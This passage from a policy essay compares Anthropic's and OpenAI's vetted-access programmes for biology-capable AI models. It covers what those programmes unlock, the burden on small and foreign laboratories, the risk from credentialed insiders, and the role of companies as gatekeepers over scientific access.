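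| What it unlocks | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards | Mainline models for approved research | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects |
| What stays restricted | Requests that the looser classifiers still flag | Uses outside the approved application | Weaponisation and other acute risks |

The programmes differ most in how much an applicant can learn before applying. OpenAI's form shows a laboratory roughly what it needs to have in place. Anthropic is more specific about which models an approved scientist can use, but a rejected applicant would have little published guidance on what to fix.

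Both companies continue to monitor users after approving them. Anthropic's 30-day storage rule also applies to Mythos 5.2. Some cybersecurity customers can keep their zero-retention terms, but Anthropic mentions no exception for life scientists. A drug company with unpublished compounds must therefore accept the storage or wait for the system that keeps the records on its own infrastructure.

### Small and foreign laboratories

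Such requirements are easier to meet for a large university or drug company, which already has compliance staff, security reviews and a legal department. A four-person laboratory may work just as carefully but have none of these. It may struggle to name a separate person to watch for insider threats, and it is unlikely to have an account representative at OpenAI, through whom applicants request the Special Access form. OpenAI's terms also make most customers liable for certain third-party claims if someone misuses their access, and a small institution may not be able to afford that liability.

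For smaller groups, Anthropic offers a team plan to verified principal investigators at academic and nonprofit institutions, who can then add the rest of their laboratory. It also lets any researcher apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. Credits alone don't help a virologist whose questions the classifier blocks, but Anthropic says that projects under its rare disease grants may be eligible for exemptions if they are likely to run into the biology classifiers. Exempting single projects is a good model for small laboratories, because the company can assess one piece of work without auditing a whole institution.

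Foreign laboratories may be denied access even with good paperwork. In June 2026 the US government suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Karo (2026) reports in *Anthropic Just Split the Frontier in Two* that when the government lifted the controls on 1 July, Fable 5 returned worldwide but Mythos 5 returned only for a limited group of approved American organisations. A vaccine laboratory in Nairobi or São Paulo could therefore use Fable 5, which blocked biology requests, but still had no access to Mythos 5, which was meant for biologists.

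Anthropic now offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations and does not limit access to American ones. It has also shown that it can vet organisations abroad by extending its cybersecurity programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. But checking a small institute in a country with few public records costs more and is less conclusive, so a cautious company will tend to favour applicants it already knows. Exclusion can also weaken security, because a scientist with no legitimate route may turn to a reseller, which hides the user's identity from the company.

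### Scientists with valid credentials

A passport and a university post prove someone's identity but not their intentions. The scientists in Anthropic's misuse cases had real affiliations, and at least one group planned to work at a military institute. OpenAI requires that research fit the institution's mission, but this would not necessarily stop such a group, because studying dangerous pathogens is the stated mission of many defence laboratories.

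Insiders also weaken the argument that vetted users pose less risk, because a trained virologist with a working laboratory could do far more damage with a good answer than a novice could. If approved users are 100 times less likely to cause harm but the expected damage per harmful user is 100 times greater, the vetted group is as dangerous per person as the public.

Vetting is only one layer of protection. Classifiers still apply to approved users, the company can trace their activity to a named institution, and colleagues may notice something wrong. These measures should deter someone with a career to lose. They are much weaker against a state programme, because the institution itself would be part of the plan, and it would fill in the form, appoint the insider-threat lead and decide whether to report misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI has applicants attest to their own controls, and its terms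 don't commit the company to inspecting them.

Vetted access works best against outsiders who pretend to be scientists. It protects less against real scientists who intend harm, so for them the restrictions that remain after approval matter more than the vetting. A specialist developing a treatment seldom needs help turning an agent into a weapon, so blocking that help for everyone does little to hinder legitimate research.

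### Private companies as gatekeepers

Under these programmes, a company's staff decide which scientists can use the most capable tools. OpenAI can suspend a customer at its sole discretion and without a refund. An organisation can't avoid Anthropic's vetting by paying more. This is reassuring for security but leaves a rejected laboratory with few options.

The companies also have a stake in whom they approve. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic's biology work had moved beyond computer evaluations and that the company was expanding a drug programme. Anthropic therefore decides whether other drug developers may use a model that its own scientists already have. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI, an AI research group, similarly argued that Fable 5's restrictions on AI research, which Anthropic at first applied without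 telling users, widened the gap between Anthropic and independent researchers. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has turned down a biologist for competitive reasons, but outsiders could not easily tell if it had.

One reply is that a company which knows its product could help someone build a weapon has to restrict it somehow, and that vetting some scientists is better for science than refusing everyone. Competition also limits the damage. A laboratory that Anthropic rejects can apply to OpenAI, use a more permissive model or run an open-weight one, and Perla's customers show that blocks make some users want to rely less on Claude. But competition helps less with work that only the best model can do, and it also leads customers to push companies towards looser safeguards as well as fairer ones.

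Governments could decide who gets access instead, with more legitimacy and a duty to give reasons. But the American directive of June 2026 sorted people by nationality, not research, and so cut off honest foreign scientists too. Companies could address much of the complaint without handing the whole decision to a government if they published their criteria, gave reasons for each rejection and allowed appeals to someone outside the company. OpenAI's terms include no such appeal.
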